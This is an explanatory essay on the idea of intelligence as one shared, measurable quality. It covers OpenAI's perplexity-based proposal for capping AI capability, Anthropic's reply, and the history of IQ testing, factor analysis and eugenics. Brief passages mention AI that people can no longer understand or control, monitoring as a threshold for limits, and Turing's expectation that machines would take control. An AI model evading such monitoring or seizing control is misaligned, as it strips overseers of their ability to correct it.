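# Intelligence as one quality shared by people and machines: the history of the idea and its effect on AI policy

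## What it means to treat intelligence as one quality

People who discuss artificial intelligence (AI) often treat intelligence as a single quality that humans and machines share and that machines are steadily gaining more of. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether even human intelligence is one thing, and that disagreement now matters to the people who write rules for AI.

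A recent example comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In the same post, they asked for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually all mental tasks) becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman's shorter version: "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

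OpenAI also favors a single number, perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each point in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, averaged over the whole passage. Perplexity is the constant e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right answer a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words.

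Elon Musk goes further. He predicts that AI will exceed the total intelligence of humanity in roughly five years, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's account of his interview with *The Economist* (*Elon Musk*, 2026).

### Four claims that can come apart

On the single-quality view, intelligence is one quality that people and machines both have, in greater or lesser amounts. People who hold this view usually add that more intelligence brings more power. Together, these ideas make four claims: one quality lies behind many different abilities (unity); people and machines have the same quality (sharing); it comes in amounts, on a scale that continues past the human level (quantity); and having more of it brings more control over the world (power). Someone can accept one of these claims and doubt another, and treating them as one claim causes a good deal of confusion.

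*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), is a clear recent statement of unity, the view that intelligence is one quality. Pachocki wrote that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text, even though from a distance they can look like a collection of techniques, each aimed at its own capability. This claim is about where machine abilities come from, and a common source does not by itself establish a common quality. One school can teach both swimming and Latin without a single skill underlying both. The opposite of unity is the pluralist view, on which "intelligence" names many different abilities with no common quality behind them.

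Intelligence could be a single quality in people without being one that machines share. A psychologist might think that one feature of how brains work underlies human abilities, and that a language model has nothing of the kind. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* gives an example of how differently the same outward ability can be built. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that language models show no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

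Someone who rejects unity or sharing can still compare people with machines. On the ability-profile view, one can ask whether a model translates better than a professional translator, or finds software bugs faster than an engineer, and list the answers without combining them. Altman's phrase "relative to people" would still make sense, but it would refer to many comparisons, and anyone setting a limit would have to specify which of them counted.

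Treating intelligence as a quantity can involve weaker or stronger claims. The weakest is that systems can be ranked by how much intelligence they have. A stronger claim is that the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful, so that one model's lead over another can be twice as large as a third model's. Musk's prediction requires even more, because it adds up the intelligence of billions of people and compares the total with a machine's. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped to launch the field of artificial general intelligence, expressed the last part of the claim when he told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point." His remark requires only a ranking in which there is room above the human level.

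Even the weak form is demanding, because two measures of the same quantity should rank things in the same order, apart from some error. A test case came within days of OpenAI's proposal, when Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of its rival Anthropic, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised loss as a research tool but pointed out that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a composite measure of capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss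 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, despite its lower capability score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3, another pair from the same exchange, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149.

Composite scores of this kind usually combine results from many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models, such as a few hundred science questions with known answers.

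A defender of the quantity claim can explain the disagreement between the two numbers by saying that loss measures a half-trained model and the composite score measures the finished one. That seems a fair reply as far as it goes, and Pachocki proposed using loss alongside other measurements. But it also means that the number OpenAI likened to IQ isn't the amount of intelligence in the model people use. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports tracking perplexity but lists this gap as one of its two obvious problems. The other is that models split text into fragments differently and learn from different data, which makes scores from different companies hard to compare.

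A system's capability is what it can do when someone sets it a task. Its power is its ability to change the world, which also depends on access, resources and what other actors do. President Trump linked intelligence to power in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. He was talking about countries that own the machines. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports Altman's worry about the machines themselves, which he expressed on a podcast: "Things that we can’t understand may also be harder for us to control".

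Neither version of the power claim strictly depends on the other three. A program that was excellent at breaking into computers and bad at everything else could give its owner a great deal of control. A machine could also have more of some single quality than any human and still have little power, if it had no network connection, no money and nobody willing to act on its advice. OpenAI's proposal reflects some of this. Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which depends on people and their tools as well as on the model.

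### Essentialism, reification and suitcase words

Critics of the single-quality view tend to accuse it of either essentialism or reification. The two are different, and they may not be mistakes.

Essentialism is the belief that things sharing a name share an underlying nature that makes them what they are. This is true of gold. Every piece consists of atoms with 79 protons, and people traded gold for thousands of years before anyone knew that. But nineteenth-century chemists found that the stones people called jade were two different minerals that look alike and take a similar polish. Unity and sharing together roughly amount to essentialism about intelligence, the belief that a chess champion, a good diplomat and a capable language model all deserve the word "intelligent" because of the same thing inside them.

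Reification is treating an abstraction, such as an average or a statistical factor, as a real thing with causes and effects. The average household in a town might have 2.3 members, but no household does, and the average doesn't cause anyone to buy a bigger car. But some averages do explain things. The temperature of a gas reflects the average energy of its moving molecules, and physicists properly use temperature to explain why things melt. So it isn't enough to point out that a quantity is an average. The critic has to show that this particular average doesn't explain what people use it to explain, and the defender has to show that it does.

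Ludwig Wittgenstein offered an alternative to essentialism in *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death. He used games as his example. Solitaire has no opponent, many board games take no physical skill, and a child throwing a ball against a wall isn't trying to win. Games may have no single feature in common that makes them all games, but they have overlapping similarities, like members of a family, some of whom share a nose and others a way of walking. Wittgenstein called this family resemblance.

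Things can share a name without all having any one feature in common. Suppose four things have the features ABC, BCD, CDA and DAB. Any two of them share two features, so people understandably give them one name, even though no feature belongs to all four.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called intelligence a "suitcase word". Sinha (2026) explains in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that people have packed many distinct processes into the word, including reasoning, perception, learning, planning and self-awareness. The image is looser than family resemblance, because the things in a suitcase need not resemble one another at all. Sinha uses both ideas to argue that AI has no single technical essence and that the language of superintelligence misleads lawmakers.

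Both ideas describe how a word can work, but they can't settle whether the things a particular word names have a common nature. That takes measurement, because ordinary speakers may use a word loosely for things that do turn out to have a common nature, as they did with gold.

### What a general factor is

The measurements start from correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. To calculate it, researchers convert each person's score on each test to the number of standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) it falls above or below the average. They then multiply each person's two converted scores together and average the products. A correlation of 1 means that each person's two converted scores are equal, and 0 means that the scores have no linear relation. At 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above average on the first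 test will score, on average, half a standard deviation above average on the second.

A positive manifold is a pattern in which many different mental tests all correlate positively with one another. Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904, and researchers have found it repeatedly since. For example, four tests would show a positive manifold if every pair correlated at 0.5.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory | Puzzles |
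|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If you keep only one number per person, the first principal component, a weighted sum of test scores, preserves as much as possible of the differences between people. The four tests here are all equally correlated with one another, so they get equal weight. The variance (spread) that the component captures is the largest eigenvalue of the table, which in this case is the sum of any row: 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Each test contributes a variance of 1, so the total is 4, and the first component captures 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. The other three components capture 0.5 each, or 12.5%.

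The baseline for that 62.5% is 25%, the share each component would carry if the four tests were completely unrelated. The share also depends on the number of tests. With ten tests that all correlate at 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the share drops to 55%, even though the tests are as closely related as before. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component typically carries 40–60% of the variance in real human data.

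This summary of what test scores have in common is the general factor, or g. (Psychologists often calculate it by factor analysis, a related method that counts only the variance the tests share. In the example above that would give 50%.)

One number captures much of the pattern in the scores, but different causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose that each test score is the sum of two independent parts of equal size: one general ability, the same in all four tests, and one skill specific to that test. Every pair of tests then correlates at 0.5. Suppose instead that, as in the family-resemblance scheme, the four tests draw on four independent abilities in the combinations ABC, BCD, CDA and DAB, and that each test also draws on one skill of its own. Each score now has four equal parts, and any two tests share two of them, so every pair again correlates at 0.5. The correlation table and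 the 62.5% are the same in both cases, but in the second case no ability enters into all four tests.

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the statistical regularity in the table of correlations, and psychological g is a single capacity that causes it. Psychological g may exist, but inferring it from psychometric g without further evidence is reification. Psychologists have proposed several rival explanations for the regularity, and they can't decide among them from the correlations alone.

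The general factor, g, summarizes differences within a group of test-takers. Finding a strong general factor among people and another among AI models would therefore not show that people and machines share one quality, because the two factors could reflect unrelated qualities.

The word "general" means different things in AI and in psychology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI that matches people across most or all mental tasks, and contracts and laws define it in various ways. OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model in September 2026. Musser notes that by some older definitions it had arrived years earlier, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. In AGI, "general" refers to the range of things a system can do, which is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow,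 while Agüera y Arcas regards the first large language models as general, though they were barely articulate. In psychology, as Krakauer points out, "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not how many there are. A machine could therefore match people at every mental task without any common quality behind its skills. A group of weak models could also show strong positive correlations between abilities, even if none of them came near the human level.

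## How psychology turned intelligence into one measurable quantity

The idea that all minds lie on one scale is older than any mental test. In 1855 the English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that all intelligence is the adjustment of what goes on inside a creature to what goes on around it. A very simple animal responds only to what touches it. A person who sees a barometer fall combines that observation with a general rule and prepares for rain. Spencer thought the two differ only in degree, and that the steps between them are too small for anyone to divide minds into distinct grades. He also placed human races on the scale, with Europeans above the rest, based on anecdotes from travelers and schoolteachers.

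Spencer offered no way to measure any of this. Fourteen years later Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, tried to measure it in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He argued that people inherit mental ability just as they inherit physical build, and that "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He had no test of ability, so he used reputation as a stand-in and studied the relatives of judges, statesmen, military commanders, scientists and poets.

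Galton also divided men into grades of natural ability, seven above the average and seven below, with a few exceptional people beyond the last grade at each end. According to the table in *Hereditary Genius*, one man in four belongs to the first grade above average, one in 4,300 to the sixth and one in 79,000 to the seventh. Galton calculated these figures from the bell curve, which the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet had applied to measurements such as soldiers' chest sizes. He assumed, without counting anybody, that ability follows the same curve, yet he insisted that the figures "depend on no uncertain hypothesis". Each grade spans about 0.7 of a standard deviation, or ten points on a modern IQ scale.

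A bell curve of chest measurements is meaningful because an inch is the same length on a large man as on a small one. Without a unit of ability, anyone can adjust the spacing of a ranking until it forms a bell curve, and the equal steps between grades then come from that adjustment. Galton nevertheless used his grades to compare races. Pearson records in *Life of Francis Galton* that Galton put Black people three grades below Anglo-Saxons and attributed two of the three to natural ability.

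### Spearman's common factor

Galton expected intelligent people to have sharp senses. Minton (1998), in *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals"*, connects this view with British empiricism. Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), tested the idea on schoolchildren. At a village school he measured how well 24 children could tell apart musical notes, lights and weights. Three people graded the same children for cleverness in school or common sense outside it. Comparing each sense with each person's grades gave nine correlations, all positive, with an average of 0.38.

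Spearman thought the true figure was much higher, because errors of measurement weaken a correlation. His remedy was to divide the observed correlation by a number that reflects how well different measurements of the same thing agree:

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(agreement among the senses × agreement among the judges)

The judges' gradings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the three senses at only 0.25. The corrected figure is 0.38 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02, although a correlation can't exceed 1. A different formula gave 1.04 and 0.96, and Spearman took the average to be practically 1.00. He concluded that what the senses had in common was the same as what the judgments of intelligence had in common.

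To show that the method worked, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same numbered bands on a target, in the same order. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. The formula raised 0.52 to 1.00, which was right because their aims were identical. But the correction depends on the accuracy of the figures used in it. With so few children, the 0.25 for the senses could easily have been 0.40 in another village, and the corrected correlation would then have been 0.81.

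Spearman's better argument came from a preparatory school, where he had results in four subjects, a test of pitch and a ranking for musical talent. If one common factor produces all the correlations, the correlation between two tests should equal the strength of the first test's dependence on the factor multiplied by the strength of the second's. The correlations of any two tests with the remaining tests should then have a constant ratio. Musical talent correlated at 0.63 with classics, 0.57 with French, 0.51 with English and 0.51 with mathematics. The corresponding figures for pitch were 0.66, 0.65, 0.54 and 0.45. Dividing the music figures by the pitch figures gives 0.95, 0.88, 0.94 and 1.13, which is fairly steady for a school of 33 boys.

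Spearman named this the "Universal Unity of the Intellective Function". Despite the name, he allowed for more than one function, attributing the correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and he declined to discuss what it was. He suggested only later that it might be a kind of mental energy, but he saw uses for it sooner. People had long objected that good marks in Greek syntax don't show whether someone can command troops or govern a province. Spearman expected to calculate how accurately such marks reflected general intelligence, and how much general intelligence mattered in each post.

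### From Paris schools to the US Army

Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon had the narrower aim of helping French schools identify children who would do better in special classes, since teachers' and parents' opinions were unreliable. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) proposed a series of short tests of increasing difficulty that would take no more than twenty minutes. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In a slightly harder one, the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood. Binet wanted to assess only the child's present state, and he left open whether a child who was behind could catch up.

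Binet thought that judgment was the fundamental faculty of intelligence and that memory was separate, and he described a girl with a severe intellectual disability whose memory was much better than the examiners'. But he wrote that his scale "does not permit the measure of the intelligence", because mental qualities, unlike lengths, can't be laid against one another. The scale could rank children, and he was willing to treat that ranking as a measure for practical purposes.

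Binet and Simon's 1908 revision grouped the tests by the age at which most children passed them, which gave each child a mental age. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern divided mental age by actual age, and the American psychologist Lewis Terman later multiplied the result by 100 to give the intelligence quotient, or IQ. An eight-year-old who does as well as a typical ten-year-old has an IQ of 125. This calculation treats the step from a mental age of four to five as the same amount of intelligence as the step from thirteen to fourteen, but Binet said he didn't have equal units.

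Henry Goddard, a psychologist at an institution for people with intellectual disabilities in Vineland, New Jersey, had brought the test to the United States in 1908. His laboratory also published Binet and Simon's *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (1916) in English translation. Goddard believed that intelligence was inherited and that low intelligence led to crime and poverty. In 1917 he reported on tests of 152 Jewish, Hungarian, Italian and Russian immigrants at Ellis Island. He scored about four in five as "feeble-minded", a proportion so high that he should have doubted his scoring.

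Terman's version, the Stanford–Binet, appeared in 1916. A year later the United States entered the First World War, and psychologists persuaded the army to let them test its recruits. According to *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020), they tested 1.75 million people. The psychologists' report put the average mental age at about fourteen, and newspapers and politicians worried that the average American had the mind of an adolescent.

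The journalist Walter Lippmann answered the testers in a series of six essays. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) argued that the numbers made a test look like a ruler, although people had learned to isolate length but not intelligence. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, he imagined a committee of sports experts trying to devise a one-hour test of every man's lifelong athletic capacity. *The Abuse of the Tests* accepts that testing might help schools place children in the right classes, and Lippmann didn't want to abolish it. He objected to the testers' claim to have measured heredity because, he argued in *The Future for the Tests*, their own observations began at the age of four.

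In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring, a psychologist who had worked on the army testing program, wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a starting point, though people often quote it as a joke against the tests or as a confession that they measure nothing. He asked readers to use the narrow definition until further observation justified a wider one, and regretted that psychologists hadn't picked a more technical word than "intelligence."

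Boring believed that the tests measured a real capacity. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and special abilities to the machines that use the power. Some competent army surgeons scored badly, but by his account they had taken longer to acquire their skill. The mental age of fourteen didn't alarm him, because he took it to mean that this capacity stops growing in adolescence, as height does a little later, while knowledge and skill keep accumulating. He thought that a child's relative standing was largely settled by the age of five, but that nobody yet knew whether this was due to heredity, conditions in the womb or infancy.

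He also made a mistake that is still common. He wrote that if an ability correlates with intelligence at 0.6, we can think of it as 60% intelligence and 40% something else. Spearman had already explained that one has to square the correlation to find the share of the differences it accounts for, which in this case is 36%.

### Sterilization and immigration

Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving human stock by selective breeding. Terman and several other leading American testers belonged to the eugenics movement. Cave quotes Terman calling people he considered inferior "a grave problem because of their unusually prolific breeding".

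The American sterilization campaign began before intelligence tests arrived. Indiana passed the first compulsory law in 1907, a year before Goddard imported the Binet test. The tests then gave institutions and courts a number to cite. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a young woman, Carrie Buck. Examiners had assigned her a mental age of nine and her mother a mental age just under eight. Virginia's witnesses also thought there was something wrong with Buck's baby, who later made the honor roll at school. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws. Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000 under a 1933 law. The most common ground was "feeble-mindedness," which doctors diagnosed partly with an intelligence questionnaire.

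The link between intelligence testing and immigration law is weaker than many accounts suggest. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist, used the army data in 1923 to rank European "races", with Nordic people at the top and Mediterranean people well below. The following year, Congress limited annual immigration from each country to 2% of the number of people born there who lived in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. Italy's quota fell from about 42,000 to under 4,000. Cave lists stricter immigration laws among the results of Brigham's work. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar claim in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the best-known attack on intelligence testing.

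Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reviewed the record in 1983 and found that Congress had paid almost no attention to test results and that the law didn't mention them. Herrnstein was hardly neutral, since he later co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), which connected IQ with class and race. But many Americans wanted to keep out southern and eastern Europeans well before the army tested anyone, and Congress had already passed one set of quotas in 1921. The tests seem to have made an existing policy look scientific. Brigham withdrew his conclusions about race in 1930.

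Cave argues that this history still affects how people think about AI, but takes no side on whether general intelligence exists. The way the tests were used can't settle that question, because a government can misuse a true theory as easily as a false one. It does show how much others added to Binet's scale before courts used it. Binet ranked children at one moment in order to help them, while officials treated the same kind of score as a fixed, inherited amount.

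### One ability or several?

Psychologists disagreed about how many abilities the scores reflected. Louis Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, gave 56 tests to 240 students and reported in 1938 that the results reflected separate "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number, spatial visualization, memory and reasoning. He found no need for a general factor, but Spearman found one when he reanalyzed the same scores a year later.

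Spearman and Thurstone could both be right about the arithmetic. Factor analysis is a way to find a few dimensions that would account for a table of correlations, but the table doesn't determine where the axes go. A mapmaker can locate the same towns by how far north and east they lie, or by how far northeast and southeast, and the distances between the towns stay the same. Spearman ran his main axis through the middle of all the tests. Thurstone rotated the axes until each ran close to a cluster of similar tests, which eliminated the general factor.

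When Thurstone later tested schoolchildren and allowed the primary abilities to correlate, he found that they did. Children who were good at number tended to be good at reasoning too, so a second factor analysis, of the abilities themselves, produced a general factor again. Thurstone came to accept this weakness in his earlier result.

Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, proposed in the 1940s to split the general factor in two. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next shape in a pattern. Crystallized intelligence consists of what people have learned, such as vocabulary. The two correlate, but fluid scores start to fall in early adulthood, while vocabulary scores do not fall until decades later. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person has a single amount of intelligence.

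John Carroll tried to bring order to all this in 1993 by reanalyzing more than 460 sets of test data. He found a hierarchy with narrow abilities at the bottom, about eight broad ones (including Cattell's two) in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Most psychologists who work on test scores now use some version of it. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a "wide consensus" on the hierarchy, and adds that the specific abilities improve predictions beyond what the general factor offers. The hierarchy does little to settle whether intelligence is one quality, because pluralists can cite the broad abilities and their opponents can cite the general factor. The important question is whether the general factor corresponds to anything in a person's head.

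### Correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern of correlations Spearman had taken as evidence for a general factor can arise without one. He threw dice to generate artificial test scores that had no general factor in them, and their correlations showed the same pattern.

Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, and each person is better at some than at others. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum over the elements drawn. Two tests will share about 250 elements, because about half of the 500 in one will also be in the other. If each element has a variance of 1, the shared elements give the two scores a covariance of 250, and each score has a variance of 500. The expected correlation is therefore 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5.

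Four such tests reproduce the table of 0.5 correlations for vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and puzzles. Chance makes the correlations vary slightly, but with 1,000 elements nearly all fall between 0.45 and 0.55. About one element in sixteen enters all four tests. With ten tests, only about one in a thousand enters all of them, yet the correlations are as high as before.

Thomson's scheme also explains the constant multiples. If one test draws on a proportion p of the elements and another on a proportion q, their expected correlation is √p × √q, a product of one number for each test, as Spearman's theory required. Vocabulary might correlate strongly with the other tests because it draws on many elements, and telling weights apart might correlate weakly because it draws on few.

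Even this imaginary mind has a g that can be calculated. It is the total of all 1,000 elements, and each test that samples half of them will correlate with it at about 0.71, the same figure that a single-factor analysis would give. The total summarizes a person well, but it doesn't cause anything, because the elements produce the scores. Thomson never identified the elements, which is a weakness because a theory with a thousand unnamed parts can fit almost any table of correlations. David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn revived the theory in 2009 and concluded that test scores alone couldn't show whether Thomson or Spearman was right.

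Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in 2006. They borrowed it from ecologists' models of species that help one another to grow. A child who reads well learns more from arithmetic problems set in words, and a child with a good memory picks up vocabulary faster. Abilities that start out unrelated become correlated because each one helps the others to develop. In the simplest version of the model, each ability ends up at

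final level = its own limit + c × (the sum of the other abilities' final levels)

where c is the strength of the help. If four abilities have limits that vary independently and to the same extent, a c of only 0.16 is enough to make every pair correlate at about 0.5.

Unlike Thomson's theory, mutualism predicts how abilities change over time. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested this prediction in 2017 by giving 785 adolescents and young adults vocabulary and reasoning tests twice. Those who began with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. This is what mutualism predicts, although the study measured only two abilities. If abilities help one another so readily, training one should also improve others, but trials of brain-training programs have mostly found very little such improvement.

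Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, is closer to what psychologists know about the brain. Different tests require different specialized skills, but most also require some of the same control processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Strength in one of these skills or processes can't make up for weakness in another. Someone who handles the spatial part of a puzzle correctly 95% of the time but keeps the shapes in mind only half the time will solve about 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%, of such puzzles. The same weakness will also lower that person's scores in arithmetic and reading.

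This explains why tests of fluid reasoning and working memory tend to correlate best with other tests, a pattern that Thomson's random draw does not specifically explain. A defender of g could reply that control processes needed by nearly every test are a general ability under another name. Kovacs and Conway answer that there are several such processes and that no single one is used in every test. The two positions are closer on this point than one would expect from their labels.

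### The case for g and Gould's case against it

Defenders of g can point to studies in which the same people took several test batteries, built by different psychologists to measure different things. According to Krakauer, the general factors from those batteries correlate above 0.95. The correlations should be lower if g were an accident of which tests were chosen. Krakauer also cites evidence of a general factor in mice.

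That is strong evidence against an accident, but Thomson's imaginary mind would produce the same agreement. If two batteries have ten tests each, and each test uses half of the 1,000 elements, their total scores will correlate at about 0.91, which Spearman's correction raises to 1. The agreement shows that g is a stable summary, whatever produces it.

The other main argument is that IQ predicts how people do in life. In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, Gottfredson (1994) listed 25 conclusions she considered well established. The list appeared first in *The Wall Street Journal* and again in 1997 in the journal *Intelligence*. She described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" and wrote that IQ is probably more strongly related to important educational, occupational and social outcomes than any other single measurable trait. She described the relation as very strong in education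 and military training, moderate in social competence and modest in law-abidingness, and wrote that a high IQ helps most in complex jobs. She also wrote that racial groups in the United States differ in average scores and that there was "no definitive answer" to why.

Fifty-two professors signed Gottfredson's 1994 statement on intelligence, which she wrote in response to the furor over *The Bell Curve*. By her own account, she invited 131 academics to sign and gave them about a week, with no chance to change the wording. Of the 100 who replied in time, 48 declined. Only seven of them said the statement didn't represent the mainstream, and four objected to its conception of intelligence. Another eleven said they didn't know enough to judge, and many of the rest disliked the format or feared the consequences of signing. The list shows that belief in g was respectable and common among specialists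 in 1994, but not how common, because Gottfredson chose whom to ask.

*Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser and Boodoo, 1995), a report by a task force of the American Psychological Association, covered much of the same ground more cautiously. It put the correlation between IQ and school grades at about 0.5. For job performance, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review, for years the standard reference, gave 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues cut that to 0.31 in 2022, mainly because they thought earlier researchers had overcorrected for the fact that employers can only study the people they hired. Squaring the two correlations gives the share of the variation in job performance that IQ accounts for, which falls from 26% to 10%. Even the lower estimate is useful to an employer filling hundreds of posts, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

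Gould accepted that test scores correlate. He accused psychologists of treating g as a real thing and then using it to "rank people in a single series of worthiness", a phrase that Cave quotes. His technical argument, which relied on Thurstone, was that if one can rotate the axes and make g vanish without losing any information, there is no special reason to think g is real.

Carroll replied in 1995 that Gould had misunderstood factor analysis and neglected the work that followed Thurstone's early studies, when the separate abilities turned out to correlate and the general factor returned. Carroll seems right about that. Rotating the axes doesn't remove the positive correlations, which still need some explanation. Gould's history also had problems. He accused the nineteenth-century skull collector Samuel Morton of unconsciously skewing his measurements to favor white people. Jason Lewis and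 colleagues remeasured about half of the skulls in 2011 and found that Morton's figures were mostly accurate, though other scholars have since defended parts of Gould's criticism. Gottfredson (2003), in *Suppressing Intelligence Research*, complained that the media treat researchers in her field as "mean-spirited pseudoscientists".

None of these replies justifies the inference Gould most objected to, from a factor to a single capacity that causes people's scores. Prediction doesn't justify it either. A credit score predicts who will repay a loan, but no one thinks it measures a single quantity inside people that causes them to repay. To show that g is a cause, researchers would need to change it and find that all the test scores changed together. Schooling comes closest to such an experiment because it reliably raises IQ. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied 1,091 Scots who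 had taken an intelligence test at age eleven and took a new set of tests at about seventy. People with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted, but the results best fitted a model in which schooling improved some specific skills directly without changing the general factor.

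## How computer science took over the idea

The founders of AI research took very little from the fifty years of intelligence testing before them. Programmers began borrowing psychologists' tests in the 1960s, but AI researchers made little use of psychologists' definitions until the 2000s. Other ideas in computer science resemble Spearman's or Spencer's but have different origins.

### Turing's imitation game

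In a 1948 report, the British mathematician Alan Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept. According to *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (Proudfoot, 2014), he meant that whether something counts as intelligent depends partly on how an observer reacts to it, much as whether something is red depends partly on how it looks to people with normal eyesight. Turing thought the thing's own properties mattered too. He suggested an experiment in which a weak chess player would play against either another weak player or a person in a separate room who mechanically followed written rules. The first player might find it hard to tell which opponent they were facing.

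In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the chess game with a conversation. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He offered this question as a substitute for "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

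Turing didn't claim that a machine that succeeded at his imitation game would have the same thing inside it as a person. He raised the possibility that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do, in which case a machine could fail the game and still think. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine can in fact play the game well.

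A machine might also pass the Turing test without being intelligent. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe the objection that a machine could pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table. They add that the same objection applies to any test that considers only outward behavior, which includes most intelligence tests.

Turing also claimed that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between separate, definite states, provided someone gives it the right program. The same computer can therefore handle payrolls and play chess. This claim about generality is easy to confuse with a claim about intelligence. But all ordinary computers have this generality, apart from differences in speed and storage, so it can't be what makes one program more intelligent than another.

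Turing came closer to the claims about quantity and power in 1951. In a talk that Proudfoot quotes, he said that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and he called this prospect "remote but not astronomically remote". In a lecture from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage. These remarks imply some ranking of minds, but he didn't argue that the ranking was based on a single quality.

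Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questioning. The prediction took somewhat longer to come true. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported five-minute tests in which interrogators mistook GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a persona, for the human 73% of the time, and so were right only 27% of the time.

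In his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said that Turing intended the paper less as philosophy than as "propaganda" to make people take computers seriously. It seems to have had little early influence on the people who founded the field. John McCarthy, one of them, recalled asking a panel in about 1979 who had read the paper early in their AI work, and nobody had.

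### The Dartmouth proposal

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which outlined a two-month study for ten people at Dartmouth College. The proposal started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

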